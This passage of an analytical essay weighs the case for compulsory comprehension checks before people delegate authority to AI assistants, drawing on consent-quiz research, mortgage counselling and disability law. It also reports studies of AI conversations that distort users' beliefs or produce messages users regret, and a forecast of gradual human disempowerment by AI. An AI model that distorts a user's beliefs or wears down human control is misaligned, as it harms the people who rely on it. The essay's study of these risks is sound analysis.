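If the same happens with AI assistants, Ana will soon know that hers pays the gas bill, because she'll see it happen every month. She is more likely to forget that it is also allowed to switch her to another supplier, which it might not do for two years, or that she can stop it. A single check on the first day shows only what she understood then. It is weakest as evidence of whether she still understands the rarely used powers, which may well be the ones that can hurt her most.

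The rise after the second quiz suggests that repeating the questions helps, but people who understood the trial may have been more likely to stay in it, which would raise the average even if nobody learned anything. The study also can't show how fast people forget, because some participants took the second quiz six months after enrolment and others took it about two years after.

A translation error also spoiled one of the questions. In English, the correct answer was to agree that the medicine carried a very small chance of damaging the liver, but the Setswana version stated that the medicine would help protect the liver. The researchers noticed the error only during the analysis and then corrected the scores. Of those who took the first quiz in Setswana, 54% had wrongly agreed with the statement, which the original marking would have counted as correct.

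Knowing about the right to leave a study matters only if people use that knowledge. Nishimura and colleagues suggest that people who remember what a study is about can better decide whether to stay in it. That sounds plausible, but Chaisson and colleagues measured what participants knew, not whether those who remembered the right to leave made better use of it.

### Compulsory mortgage counselling in Chicago

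From September 2006, a short-lived Illinois law required some mortgage applicants in ten Chicago zip codes to see a financial counsellor for one to two hours before they could complete the loan. They didn't have to pass a test, and they could take the loan whatever the counsellor advised.

Many borrowers who were required to see a mortgage counsellor needed advice. *The Effectiveness of Mandatory Mortgage Counseling* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2014) reports that counsellors saw roughly 1,200 borrowers and told about half of them that they couldn't afford the loan or could barely afford it. The vast majority of borrowers with adjustable-rate offers didn't understand that their payments could change. Counsellors found signs of fraud in 9% of cases.

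Because the rules varied by credit score and type of loan, researchers could separate the effect of the advice from that of the nuisance of attending. Applicants with a credit score of 620 or below (on a scale from 300 to 850) had to attend an advice session whatever loan they chose. Those scoring 621 to 650 had to attend only if they chose certain risky loans, such as those that at first required them to pay only interest. Those with higher scores had to attend only if their loan had features from a different list, which included penalties for early repayment. Agarwal and colleagues compared how choices changed in the ten zip codes with how they changed in similar parts of Chicago. This comparison removes the effect of citywide changes, such as a fall in house prices, provided they affected both areas equally.

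Borrowers with the lowest scores, who couldn't avoid the counselling, didn't materially change the kind of loan they took. Those in the middle group became 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to choose the loans that would send them to a counsellor. High scorers didn't avoid those loans, which carried no counselling requirement for them, but they did cut back on loans with the features that triggered it. If people had simply learned from the law that some loans were dangerous, all three groups should have backed away from the same loans. They mostly backed away from the appointment instead. (The match isn't perfect, because the middle group didn't clearly cut back on loans with early-repayment penalties, which triggered counselling for them too.)

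Many lenders also stopped lending in the area, and lending fell substantially. Of the lenders that stayed, 89% still offered interest-only or adjustable-rate loans. But loans with little proof of income became much rarer, even among borrowers who had to attend counselling whichever loan they chose. Applicants had to bring proof of their income and assets to the session, and the counsellor entered the details in a state database. Agarwal and colleagues think this exposed lenders to legal risk. Community groups and mortgage brokers fought the scheme, and the state suspended it after 20 weeks.

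The advice may have done so little partly because it came too late. The American Economic Association's *Steering clear of risky mortgages* (2020), a summary of the journal version, *Financial Education versus Costly Counseling*, points out that many sessions took place only a few days before the deal closed, when borrowers seemed unable or unwilling to renegotiate. Borrowers with poor credit scores may also have had no better offer. An AI assistant would make the same timing mistake if it quizzed Ana after she had spent an hour connecting her bank account.

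Understanding might also help people manage a loan they would have taken anyway. Default rates among counselled borrowers fell at first, but the effect had almost disappeared after about 18 months. Counselling may have contributed little even to the temporary fall, because some of the lenders that left had been making predatory loans.

A compulsory test could change more than this counselling did, because a person who fails a test can't ignore the result. But the refusal would cause that change, not the person's understanding. Ben might also respond as the middle group did and accept a £200 cap on his agent's spending if it let him skip the questions. The cap would probably protect him better than a correct answer would. Or he might switch to an assistant that asked no questions.

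### People who already understand

Chloe already understands her mandate, so she has nothing to learn from any of this. Real people with a lot of experience seem to have trouble keeping control of agents. Some of the software practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study admitted growing less careful, and the users in *Babysitting AI Agents* thought the worst failures were the hardest to notice. These are self-reports, and they don't show that anyone fully understood an agent they later lost control of. They do suggest that knowing what an agent may do is different from noticing what it is doing, and a check before delegation can test only the knowledge.

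Chloe also raises the larger problem that people may understand exactly what they are giving up and still have good reasons to give it up. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about gradual disempowerment on such reasons.

The argument starts from society's dependence on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does most of the work, those wages disappear, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

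Governments similarly depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits to today's oil states, which can listen less to their citizens because they don't rely on taxing them. Cultural movements that destroyed their own followers have historically tended to die out with them, which limited harmful ideas. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas without human followers.

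Even people who understand what they are handing over face several pressures to do it. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and governments face the same pressure from rival governments. An AI system can be copied in minutes, whereas a skilled worker takes years to train. Firms and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes people less capable and further delegation more attractive.

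Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy part of society may not be able to rescue the others. If governments taxed AI profits and shared out the money, for instance, citizens could end up dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. In the milder of their scenarios, people stay rich but lose their say over where the economy goes, and in the worse one they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

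Understanding does little to prevent delegation under this kind of competition. Suppose 1,000 shopkeepers could each save £500 a year by letting an agent do their purchasing, but each handover costs every shopkeeper £1 a year because suppliers gradually stop dealing with humans. If all of them hand over, each saves £500 and loses £1,000. But whatever the others do, each shopkeeper is £499 better off handing over, so all 1,000 could explain this perfectly and still do it.

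Understanding could still help, because the shopkeepers would need it to agree on a limit or vote for one. But they would have to understand the combined effect of everyone's choices, and a check on Ben's mandate covers only his own. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that profit from AI to use their money to influence policy and public opinion, so an informed majority might not get its way.

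Their argument is a forecast, and a critic could reject some of its premises. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including theirs, assume uninterrupted AI progress. The pressure they describe also varies a lot between people. It applies much more to Ben, who has rivals, than to Chloe, who can choose her own holidays without risking bankruptcy.

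For Chloe, the more relevant pressure is what Kulveit and colleagues call network effects, which they compare to needing a lawyer to deal with the courts. Once enough of her friends let their assistants arrange dinners with each other, planning one by hand becomes a chore for everybody. Chloe could then understand that she was losing the habit of deciding things and still find it too lonely to go without an assistant.

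### Deferring to AI in real conversations

There is some direct evidence on people who let an AI decide for them. The four researchers behind *Who's in Charge?*, two of them at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count someone as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
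- their value judgements aren't true to their own values;
- their actions, or actions taken for them, don't fit those values.

A conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured how much potential it had to produce these results.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% in those about software. These figures are approximate. Over 95% of the AI ratings checked were within one level of the human rating, but the scale has only four levels.

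In some conversations, people asked the AI for the exact wording of a message to a partner or relative, sent it, and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. They think the true rate is probably higher, since many people who regret a message won't return to tell the AI.

A comprehension check probably wouldn't have helped the people who regretted their messages. They knew the AI had written the words, and they sent the messages themselves, so they could easily have answered a question such as "Who will write your messages?" Several said they should have listened to their intuition, which suggests they needed time to think more than they needed information.

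In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, potentially disempowering conversations got much less approval than average when people had already acted against their values. Conversations in which people had apparently taken on false beliefs still got more approval than average, presumably because those people hadn't realised that the beliefs were false. So people do object to a bad result once they see it, and understanding can help them see it sooner.

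Under the definition in *Who's in Charge?*, Chloe may not be disempowered. The paper says that deferring to someone isn't a problem in itself, and that adults sometimes choose to give up authority. Chloe meets all three conditions for being empowered if she sees her situation accurately, really values a life with fewer decisions, and has an assistant that acts as she would want. Yet her small transfers still add to the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A check designed to protect Chloe would give no reason to stop her, so a society worried about the total loss would need a different reason.

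Chloe's position could still get worse even if her understanding doesn't change. The researchers describe someone who values a forest but, short of time, asks an AI to write their comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't reflect their view, they have acted against their own values, even though they know the facts and still care about the forest. Chloe runs this risk every time her assistant speaks for her, and the more she delegates, the fewer of its comments she will read.

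### What a check could still do

Someone who favours a compulsory check could concede most of this, including that people who pass may hand over nearly as much as they would have anyway. The check might still slow down careless transfers, preserve the knowledge people need to take back their authority, and leave a record of what they agreed to.

The Chicago scheme supports the claim about careless transfers, because borrowers often chose a safer loan when that let them avoid an appointment. A few questions are much less of a nuisance than a two-hour meeting, so their effect would probably be smaller. They might still stop someone from giving an assistant access to everything just because that was the quickest option. But the borrowers who switched loans did so without any counselling, so a waiting period or an extra step for the broadest permissions might work as well as a quiz, and wouldn't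 turn Ana away for a wrong answer.

The case for preserving knowledge is stronger, because only questions or reminders can do that. In Botswana, people's understanding of their right to leave declined, then recovered as the quizzes continued. If Ana's assistant asked her every few months how she would stop it, she might remember, and her niece would find out if she had forgotten.

But someone who knows how to withdraw authority may still be unable to manage without the assistant. After five years, Chloe may know which button stops hers but not which bills are due, or to whom. *Who's in Charge?* argues that losing a skill isn't always disempowering, and gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Chloe's case is different if she wants to stop using the assistant, because she then needs the knowledge she has lost. Handling her own affairs for one month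 a year might keep that knowledge fresh, which a quiz about her mandate would not do.

A record of users' answers could change the company's behavior more than the users'. In Chicago, the state database seems to have made lenders more cautious, although the advice didn't change what counselled borrowers chose. If a regulator could see that 60% of an assistant's users wrongly believed it would ask before spending money, the developer would have a strong reason to fix the explanation or the product. A record that only the developer could see would help users less, and the developer might use their correct answers against them in a dispute.

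Records could also help address people's collective loss of influence, which no individual check can solve. Kulveit and colleagues want society to measure this loss, for example by tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision and how many major corporate decisions they make. Developers could supply some of this data by reporting the total authority their users had handed over. They would need to log the mandates, but they wouldn't need to quiz anyone.

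## Who fails compulsory tests and what happens to them

A compulsory check takes most people a few minutes, but anyone who fails doesn't get the help they asked for. The best evidence on who fails comes from medical research, because some researchers record every attempt at a consent quiz and turn away volunteers who never pass.

### Twenty-one simple questions

A biobank stores blood samples and health records for later research. Donating is fairly safe, since the main risks are a needle and some loss of privacy, so a quiz for donors should be among the easiest consent quizzes. Laura Beskow, who studies research ethics, spent several years developing such a quiz with colleagues.

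In *Informed consent for biobanking*, Beskow, Dombeck and colleagues first asked 51 genome scientists, biobank managers, ethics specialists and community representatives what a donor has to know. For each of the 16 topics in a model consent form, these experts identified the least a donor could say that would still show enough understanding for valid consent. They were told that a coordinator would explain the topic again to a donor who left out something essential, and that a donor who still couldn't give the minimum answer would not be enrolled. After three rounds of online surveys in 2013, at least 70% of the panel agreed on 15 of the 16 topics, all except a US law against genetic discrimination.

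The researchers turned the panel's answers into 21 true-or-false statements, which appear in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *True/False Comprehension Assessment for Biobanking*. Most are simple, such as "Once I sign up, I cannot leave the Biobank", which is false. A few are subtler. It is false that someone could "easily" trace a donor's information in an outside database back to them, but true that there is a small chance of it. One statement is about the discrimination law, so a donor could miss the full score over a fact that the panel never agreed was essential.

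Beskow, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Improving biobank consent comprehension*, then gave the quiz to a national sample of Americans online. They randomly assigned people at four levels of education to read either a traditional consent form or a simplified one. Anyone who got a question wrong reread the relevant part of the form and answered a second question on the same topic.

Only 20% got everything right at first, though the average score was 83%. After the review and the second try, about a third still fell short of the full score that the panel's standard requires for valid consent to donate a blood sample. That share is weighted to represent English-speaking US adults.

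The simplified form was no worse than the traditional one, but it didn't significantly help the people with the least education, whom the researchers had expected it to help. Rereading and retesting raised scores at every level of education, but the least educated group still had trouble.

Real donors don't seem to do better than people answering an online survey, who have little reason to concentrate. Kasperbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Biobank Consent into a Healthcare Setting*, put 11 of the same questions to patients who had joined a biobank while waiting for a doctor or a blood test. The researchers had already cut the consent form from over 2,600 words to about 1,200 and added an illustration. The first 114 patients answered 53% of the questions correctly. The researchers then added six bullet points at the end of the form, mostly about things people had misunderstood.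 Another 144 patients also scored 53%, and none of the 258 had a perfect score.

These patients took the quiz some days after enrolling, so some had probably forgotten things they once knew. They were also in a clinic and may have been worried, tired or distracted. But someone setting up an assistant to deal with a pile of unpaid bills may be in a similar state.

### The experts back down

In *Exploring understanding of “understanding”*, Beskow and Weinfurt went back to the panel about the third who fail. They showed the experts how many people had still got each question wrong at the second try, and asked whether those people should be able to enrol in the biobank.

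The panel confirmed its earlier view on some topics but no longer agreed on others. At least 70% of the experts had called the facts in the second group essential, but now more than 30% of those who replied would enrol people who didn't know them. "We all kinda backed down", one panel member said later. Another noticed that colleagues were reluctant to turn anyone away, however important they had said the facts were. Many experts chose "additional review", although the people in question had already reviewed the form once. Beskow and Weinfurt suspect that some chose it to put off the decision.

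The researchers then interviewed about half of the panel. More than three-quarters of the interviewees still wanted a minimum that donors must understand, and about two-thirds of those thought falling short should have a consequence. Yet about half of all interviewees would let people who fell short enrol anyway. One ethicist found it troubling to care so much about whether consent forms were understandable and still not want to exclude people who didn't understand them.

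Some interviewees who would enrol people despite a failed quiz said that biobanks are low-risk and that ethics committees and other safeguards protect donors. Others cited the value of the research or appealed to autonomy, and one said that if people would rather think about lunch during the explanation, that is up to them. But one expert worried that donors who misunderstood the project would spread their misunderstanding to their communities.

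They also disagreed about the blood sample. One ethicist said a person who doesn't realise someone will stick a needle in them probably shouldn't have it done. Another would explain again that the blood was for research and not for the donor's health, but wouldn't mind much if the donor still didn't understand. Both could be right on Millum and Bromwich's account of consent, because the donor is agreeing to the needle but may only need a fair chance to learn what the sample is for.

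The interviewers also asked about a late-stage trial of a cancer drug, which could seriously harm people. Everyone thought comprehension mattered more in that trial, but nearly all kept the same opinion about whether to exclude people who lacked it. This is odd if low risk was the real reason for letting donors in.

Some of the experts on the panel probably lowered the standard because too many people missed it. They had known from the start that failing would mean exclusion, and the results only told them how many people would fail. A fact doesn't become less essential because many people don't know it, and a few interviewees said that the failure rates were irrelevant for this reason. A more charitable explanation for the panel's retreat is that its original list was too long. One member admitted to having taken for granted how much people would understand, and the results may have prompted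 a more careful look at what a donor really needs to know.

The set of interviews was small, and Beskow and Weinfurt call the proportions preliminary. They suggest that treating understanding as an aspiration, as Sreenivasan does, may fit real decisions better than requiring it. Their paper, *Exploring Understanding of “Understanding”*, drew thirteen published replies. *Health care users’ acceptance of broad consent for storage of biological materials*, a study from Uganda, notes that regulations and national guidelines list what a consent form should cover but lack guidance on what to do when someone doesn't understand it.

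Beskow and Weinfurt advise research teams to find out how many people would miss a threshold before setting it. AI companies should probably do the same. If experts with no sales to lose relaxed their standard when they saw the failure rate, a company losing a third of its new customers would presumably relax its own sooner. It could start by dropping the hard questions, which might be the important ones.

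### Explaining it again

People do much better when someone explains what they missed. In *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients*, the physician Rebecca Sudore's team tested this on 204 people aged 50 or over, 40% of whom had limited literacy. They were joining a trial of better forms for advance directives, which record patients' wishes about future medical treatment. Staff read out a consent form in language suitable for an 11- or 12-year-old, then asked seven questions. They explained again whatever the person got wrong and retested them until every answer was right.

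*Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients* (2006) reports that only 28% of participants answered everything correctly the first time, but 80% had done so after the second round, and 98% of those who engaged with the process eventually did. Sudore says in a UCSF announcement (2006) that the team designed this method, called "teach-to-goal", to protect the patients in the trial, because most consent forms require an end-of-high-school reading level.

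People with lower literacy needed more rounds to pass, and so did Black participants, even after the researchers adjusted for literacy and other characteristics. The study doesn't explain the racial difference. A short reading test may miss differences in the quality of people's schooling, and some people may have been less at ease with a researcher questioning them. Nearly all the volunteers passed with enough attempts, but a check that allowed only one would have turned away 72% of them, disproportionately Black people and people with lower literacy.

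*“Teach-to-Goal” to Better Assess Informed Consent Comprehension among Incarcerated Clinical Research Participants* (Ahalt, Sudore and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar test in a jail. Researchers asked 129 inmates, whose average age was 59, nine questions about a health study. Fewer than half answered all nine correctly at first, but only four still couldn't after three tries.

| Study | Who took the quiz | Questions | All correct at first | Still not all correct after the second try | Never all correct |
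|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beskow and colleagues | US adults, online | 21 | 20% | about 33% | no further tries |
| *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients* | 204 patients, in person | 7 | 28% | 20% | 2% |
| Ahalt and colleagues | 129 older jail inmates, in person | 9 | 46% | 10% | 3% |

The jail inmates and the older patients did better than the general public, although both groups had more obvious disadvantages. The quizzes differed in length and difficulty, so the results aren't directly comparable, and it is easier to get seven answers right than 21. But both in-person studies had trained staff who could explain things again, while people in the online survey had to reread the same text. An AI assistant's check would also run on a screen, though the assistant could talk the person through their mistakes.

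A study in Haiti suggests that failure often depends more on the explanation than on the person. In *Comprehension during informed consent in a less-developed country*, Fitzgerald, Marotte and colleagues (2002) required volunteers for a study of HIV transmission to score at least 12 out of 15 on an oral exam about the consent form. Mantell reported for the news site SciDev.Net that only 20% of those given a conventional explanation passed, compared with 80% of those given a fuller one by a Haitian social worker using visual props. The gap is very large, although only 15 people were in the group that had a single meeting.

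Fitzgerald concluded that people in poorer countries can understand a complex consent form if researchers explain it carefully enough. He also wanted such exams to become routine in trials there. The two conclusions are related, because without the exam the researchers might never have known that their usual explanation didn't work.

The quiz itself doesn't seem to upset many people. Sugarman, Corneli and colleagues (2011), in *Are there adverse consequences of quizzing during informed consent for HIV research?*, surveyed 525 people who injected drugs and had taken a consent quiz for a trial in China and Thailand. Of these, 97% thought a quiz was a good way to tell whether someone understood, while 6% had felt pressured and 5% anxious. People with the least schooling were the most likely to say they didn't mind. Some may have answered favorably out of politeness to the researchers who had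 just quizzed them. Still, the survey suggests that a quiz doesn't necessarily humiliate people with little education, though being turned away might.

### An exam for giving away a genome

The Harvard Personal Genome Project has run one of the strictest consent tests. Its volunteers publish their genomes online, often with their health records, for anyone to study. The researchers don't promise privacy, because they think nobody could keep that promise. To make sure volunteers understand what they are agreeing to, the project requires them to pass an online exam on basic genetics, research on human subjects, the project's procedures and the risks. Volunteers can retake the exam, but they must eventually answer every question correctly.

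*Harvard Personal Genome Project* (Ball, Bobe and colleagues, 2014) followed the 2,294 accounts opened between June 2012 and December 2013. About half of them (1,143) led to enrolment. Of the 1,151 that didn't, 674 (59%) stopped at the exam. Among people who passed, 90% signed the consent form. These figures imply that about a third of the people who reached the exam went no further.

Only 26 people, less than 1% of everyone who had enrolled since 2010, later withdrew. Of the nine who gave reasons, five had become worried about privacy and four were frustrated with the project's timeline and requirements. In 2013, researchers showed that they could identify some people from public genetic data, and another group did similar work with the project's own data. Nobody withdrew because of this work, and Ball and colleagues take that as a sign that participants had understood how public their data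 was.

This result is very favorable to supporters of compulsory checks, but it provides no information about the 674 people who stopped at the exam.

### Uninformed, unwilling or discouraged

Some of the 674 people may have been unable to learn the material. Others may have learned enough to decide against joining, and others may have understood the project and wanted to join but got tired of the exam. Nobody seems to have asked them which group they were in. A check works as intended when it stops the first group, and works even better if it helps the second group decide, but stopping the third group is a mistake.

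Ball and colleagues think that many of the people who dropped out during enrolment realised they didn't want to volunteer. This is plausible because the study guide and the exam make clear that participants shouldn't expect to benefit. The 10% who passed the exam but never signed up seem the most likely to have understood the project and then declined. Anyone who changed their mind while reading the study guide would have had no reason to finish the exam, so many others could also have decided against volunteering.

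In the biobank survey by Beskow and colleagues, people with higher comprehension scores were more willing to take part. That may be because a biobank is fairly harmless, or because people who already liked the idea read the form more closely. Koblin and colleagues found the opposite among potential volunteers for HIV vaccine trials, who faced bigger risks.

There is better evidence that the exam discouraged people. According to an account on the Personal Genome Project's website, a staff member found in the 2011 user logs that for every person who enrolled, another had given up at the exam. One section had nine questions, and anyone who got one wrong had to repeat the whole section without learning which answer was wrong. Even among those who eventually enrolled, one in ten took that section at least a dozen times. Many users also couldn't tell where to find the correct answers. The exam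 "wasn't meant to be exclusive", according to the account, and the project welcomed people who had taught themselves.

Someone who takes the same section twelve times clearly wants to join. It seems very likely that other people who wanted to join gave up after three or four attempts.

The staff then redesigned the exam, cutting the longest section to six questions and placing the study material beside the questions it covered. The share of accounts that led to enrolment rose from 41.1% of those opened before June 2012 to 49.8% of those opened afterwards, when the new exam was in use. If the redesign caused the whole increase, the old exam had stopped about nine in every hundred people who opened an account from enrolling, for reasons that had little to do with whether they wanted to join. Some of the increase may have other causes, and an easier exam may have let in more people who didn't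 understand.

The low withdrawal rate doesn't show what the exam achieved. People who get through a demanding exam for a project that offers them no direct benefit are probably enthusiasts, who would tend to stay even if the exam had taught them nothing. They may also see little point in leaving, since data that has been public for a year is hard to take back. To find out what difference the exam made, the project would have had to let some people join without it and compare how many in each group later regretted joining.

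The project could also justify losing good volunteers more easily than an AI company could justify refusing Ana. Someone who wrongly fails the genome exam misses a chance to help science, while someone who wrongly passes may publish information about themselves and their relatives that they can't withdraw. Strictness makes sense when wrongly admitting someone does much more damage than wrongly excluding them. With Ana's bills, a wrong refusal also does real and immediate damage.

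### What the law assumes about people

A compulsory check treats everyone as lacking understanding until they prove otherwise. By contrast, under England's Mental Capacity Act, adults are presumed to have the capacity to make decisions unless someone establishes that they lack it. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because they made an unwise decision, or before all practicable steps to help them have failed. A person counts as able to understand if they can follow an explanation suited to their circumstances, such as one in simple language or with pictures. Someone who can remember the relevant facts for only a short time may still have capacity.

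These principles don't directly forbid a check, because they govern how other people treat someone whose capacity is in doubt and don't oblige a company to accept every customer. The presumption also concerns a person's ability to understand, while the check tests whether they actually do.

But the principles are a good guide to how a check should treat people. The check would include reading the questions aloud and explaining the mandate again, without anyone having to complain first. Ana wouldn't lose marks for knowingly accepting a risk that the developer thought unwise. The developer would also have to be careful with the results, because a bank or an impatient relative might treat a failed quiz as proof that Ana can't manage her affairs, when it might only show that she couldn't read the screen.

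Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, including the power to make contracts and manage their own money. It also requires governments to give them access to the support they may need to use that capacity. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention rejects taking away people's legal capacity because they do badly on an assessment of their decision-making abilities. It wants governments to replace substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for the person, with supported decision-making. Many governments that have joined the convention still use capacity tests, for example in England, so the committee's interpretation remains in dispute.

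Someone who holds the committee's view would object that a pass mark makes disabled people's access to a service depend on abilities they need support with. They would object even though a check that everyone takes doesn't single out disabled people, and a private company that refuses a customer doesn't remove her legal capacity.

*From Methodological Challenges to Recommendations for Future Practice* describes how a study supported people with intellectual disabilities through the consent process. The process used illustrations and simple language, stressed the right to refuse, and involved a support person where necessary. *Increasing participation of people with thought disorder in clinical research* deals with people whose thinking is disorganised, as it can be in schizophrenia. Their main difficulty with consent is retaining information, which Ana also finds difficult. The paper's suggestions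 include repeating the key facts, asking for consent in advance while symptoms are mild, and bringing in an advocate. For Ana, this might mean going through the mandate on a good day with her niece beside her.

An AI assistant could be a form of support. If it reads a letter aloud, explains it, and asks Ana what she would like to do, it helps her make her own decision. Refusing her this help because she did badly on a quiz would be like refusing someone glasses because they failed an eye test. But if the assistant pays, signs and replies without asking her, it is much closer to deciding for her, which the committee wants to move away from. A supporter of Article 12 therefore has reason to care about what Ana is delegating, and shouldn't simply want every assistant to accept every user.

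From the late nineteenth century until the 1960s, many southern US states required would-be voters to pass a test by reading or explaining a text to a local official. Officials could choose the text and judge the answer, and they used this discretion to keep Black citizens from voting. Even an honest official would have excluded people because the same states had given them poor schools or none. Congress suspended the tests in much of the South in 1965 and later banned them nationwide.

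Voter literacy tests restricted a basic political right and were never seriously thought to protect the people who failed them, whereas a check on delegation is supposed to help the person who takes it. However, if an AI model marks spoken answers, its marking would also involve discretion that is hard to inspect, and it might give lower marks to some accents or dialects without anyone intending it. Black patients in Sudore's study needed more rounds of explanation, so a developer would need to look at who fails its check as well as how many.

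### The argument from prisons

Researchers who want to include vulnerable people in studies make the case for testing them. Ahalt and colleagues accept that prisoners should have fair access to studies that might improve their health, and they complain that there is too little such research. They also note that US researchers have a history of exploiting prisoners. The rules that followed mainly address coercion. They limit the risks of studies and require a prisoner representative on the review board, but they don't require anyone to check that a prisoner has understood the study.

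Ahalt and colleagues think this leaves a large gap. Prisoners are more likely than other people to have had little schooling, and they have high rates of brain injury, mental illness and drug use, all of which can affect comprehension. Older prisoners often have hearing loss or early dementia. A researcher reading from a script could easily miss these problems, because a person who doesn't understand can still nod politely and sign.

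In the jail study, four people were ready to sign a form that staff had read to them in very simple language, with no time limit. After three tries, they still couldn't answer all the questions about it, so the researchers left them out. Without the test, they would have joined a study they didn't understand, and nobody would have noticed. Before joining, the other 66 people who had made mistakes at first learned what they had missed.

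A recruiter quoted in *Strategies for engaging “hard-to-reach” populations in a panel for digital health research* describes the same problem outside prison. Many of the people this recruiter works with can't read enough Dutch to follow the consent letter, and they sign it because someone they trust has explained it. "How ethical is that?" the recruiter asks. Without a test, these people don't risk being excluded, but the researcher may never learn that their consent isn't informed.

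Ahalt and colleagues recognise that excluding the four people who failed may have left out people with dementia, whose health the study should have covered. They suggest that if a substantial share of participants can't pass, researchers consider other designs, such as having a legally appointed surrogate give consent. Even in a prison, where the case for protection is among the strongest, they treat the test as a way to find people who need a different approach. *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans*, which uses Sudore's method, has a simpler rule that makes anyone who fails three times ineligible.

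### Both arguments and Ana

Both sides have in mind people like Ana, who may have the most to gain from an assistant. She is more likely than Ben or Chloe both to fail a check and to come to harm without one.

She would probably fail a written quiz with one attempt, as most people in these studies did, including many who read well. She would have a much better chance if someone read the questions to her and patiently explained what she had missed, since nearly all of Sudore's patients eventually passed that way. Her memory makes her case harder than most of theirs, because she might forget by the next day what she had understood when she passed.

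The argument from prisons supports asking Ana the questions, but gives much less support to turning her away. The jail inmates who failed lost a place in a research study, while Ana would go home to the same unopened letters. The argument from exclusion shows that refusing Ana may be unjust, but not that the developer should avoid finding out what she understands. Someone could accept both arguments and conclude that the assistant should ask the questions but respond to a failure with something other than refusal. The proposal for a compulsory check, at least in its simple form, doesn't allow this.

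Another objection is that nobody's protection should depend on a quiz. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) discuss AI systems that screen people for tuberculosis and other diseases in sub-Saharan Africa, sometimes with no clinician reviewing the result. They argue that patients there are adequately protected only if they happen to know that an AI is involved, and that people with more education or better access to technology are more likely to know. They want developers to tell patients about the AI, but also to make human override a structural requirement. Patients would then have some protection even if the explanation failed. Ana needs this kind of protection more than Chloe does, and a check alone would protect her least, because she would either fail and get no help or pass and soon forget the answers.

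A high pass rate could hide all this. If an assistant had ten million users and 97% passed its check, as in the jail, where staff explained everything in person, it would still turn away about 300,000 people. They would probably include many who were old, ill or poorly schooled, and who would be the least able to complain or find help elsewhere.

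## When passing a test proves little

People can pass a comprehension check without understanding what it tests. They may guess, recognise a phrase from the previous screen or have an AI supply the answers, and the assistant then spends their money as if they had understood. A failed check at least shows the developer that something went wrong, but a false pass looks the same as a real one. Before anyone takes the test, though, a designer can work out how often guessing will succeed.

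### Passing by luck

Someone who tosses a coin for each answer on a check with two yes-or-no questions has a 25% chance of passing (½ × ½). If the check allows three tries, that chance rises to 58% (1 − 0.75³). A guesser who remembers which combinations failed does better still, because there are only four. If the screen shows which answer was wrong, anyone can pass on the second try by changing it.

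Ten true-or-false questions with a pass mark of eight are much harder to pass by guessing. Of the 1,024 possible sets of answers, 56 have at least eight right, so a guesser has a 5.5% chance of passing. With twenty tries, the chance of passing at least once is about two-thirds. *Reported willingness to participate in a hypothetical HIV vaccine trial*, a study in Kenya, required eight right answers out of ten and allowed only two attempts. If its questions were true-or-false, a guesser would have passed about 11% of the time.

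Offering four options for each question helps more than limiting the number of tries. It cuts the chance of guessing at least eight out of ten correctly from 5.5% to about 0.04%, but only if the wrong options are plausible. If two of the four options are obviously wrong on every question, the chance is 5.5% again.

Few people guess every answer. A more realistic case is someone like Ben, who might know seven of the ten facts about his agent but not how much it may spend, whether it can sign contracts or how to stop it. He needs to guess only one of those three correctly to pass, and with a 50% chance on each, he passes 87.5% of the time.

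Retakes can help if someone first explains what the person missed, as in Sudore's study. Without that explanation, a retake mostly gives the person another chance to pass by luck.

### Failing by accident

Requiring a perfect score makes it harder to pass by guessing, but it also fails some people who understand the material. They overlook a "not", press the wrong button, or think of an exception that the question's author didn't. Someone who answers each question correctly 90% of the time gets nine out of nine only 39% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself nine times). The Harvard genome project's longest module used to require nine out of nine.

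The table shows how the two kinds of error trade off in a check with ten true-or-false questions and one attempt. Guessers have a 50% chance of getting each question right, and people who understand have a 90% chance.

| Right answers needed | Guessers who pass (false passes) | People who understand but fail (false fails) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17.2% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| 9 | 1.1% | 26.4% |
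| 10 | 0.1% | 65.1% |

Suppose 1,000 people take the check, of whom 800 understand the mandate and 200 guess. With a pass mark of eight, about 11 guessers pass and 56 people who understand fail. Raising the mark to ten keeps out nearly all of those guessers, but it also fails another 465 people who understand. The higher mark is worthwhile only if passing a guesser does more than about 40 times as much harm as failing someone who understands. That might be true when the assistant would be selling someone's house, but it's hard to believe for a gas bill.

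Unlimited retakes create the opposite problem by letting guessers pass. If everyone could take the same test up to twenty times with a pass mark of eight, nearly all of the 800 would pass, along with about 135 of the guessers. About one in seven of the people who passed would have understood nothing.

These figures assume that a person's chance of answering one question correctly doesn't depend on their other answers, which isn't quite true. In the biobank survey by Beskow and colleagues, the average score on 21 questions was 83%. If everyone had had the same 83% chance on each question, only 2% would have got all of them right, but 20% did. Some people evidently knew nearly everything and others missed a lot. The table therefore illustrates the trade-off only roughly and doesn't predict who would fail.

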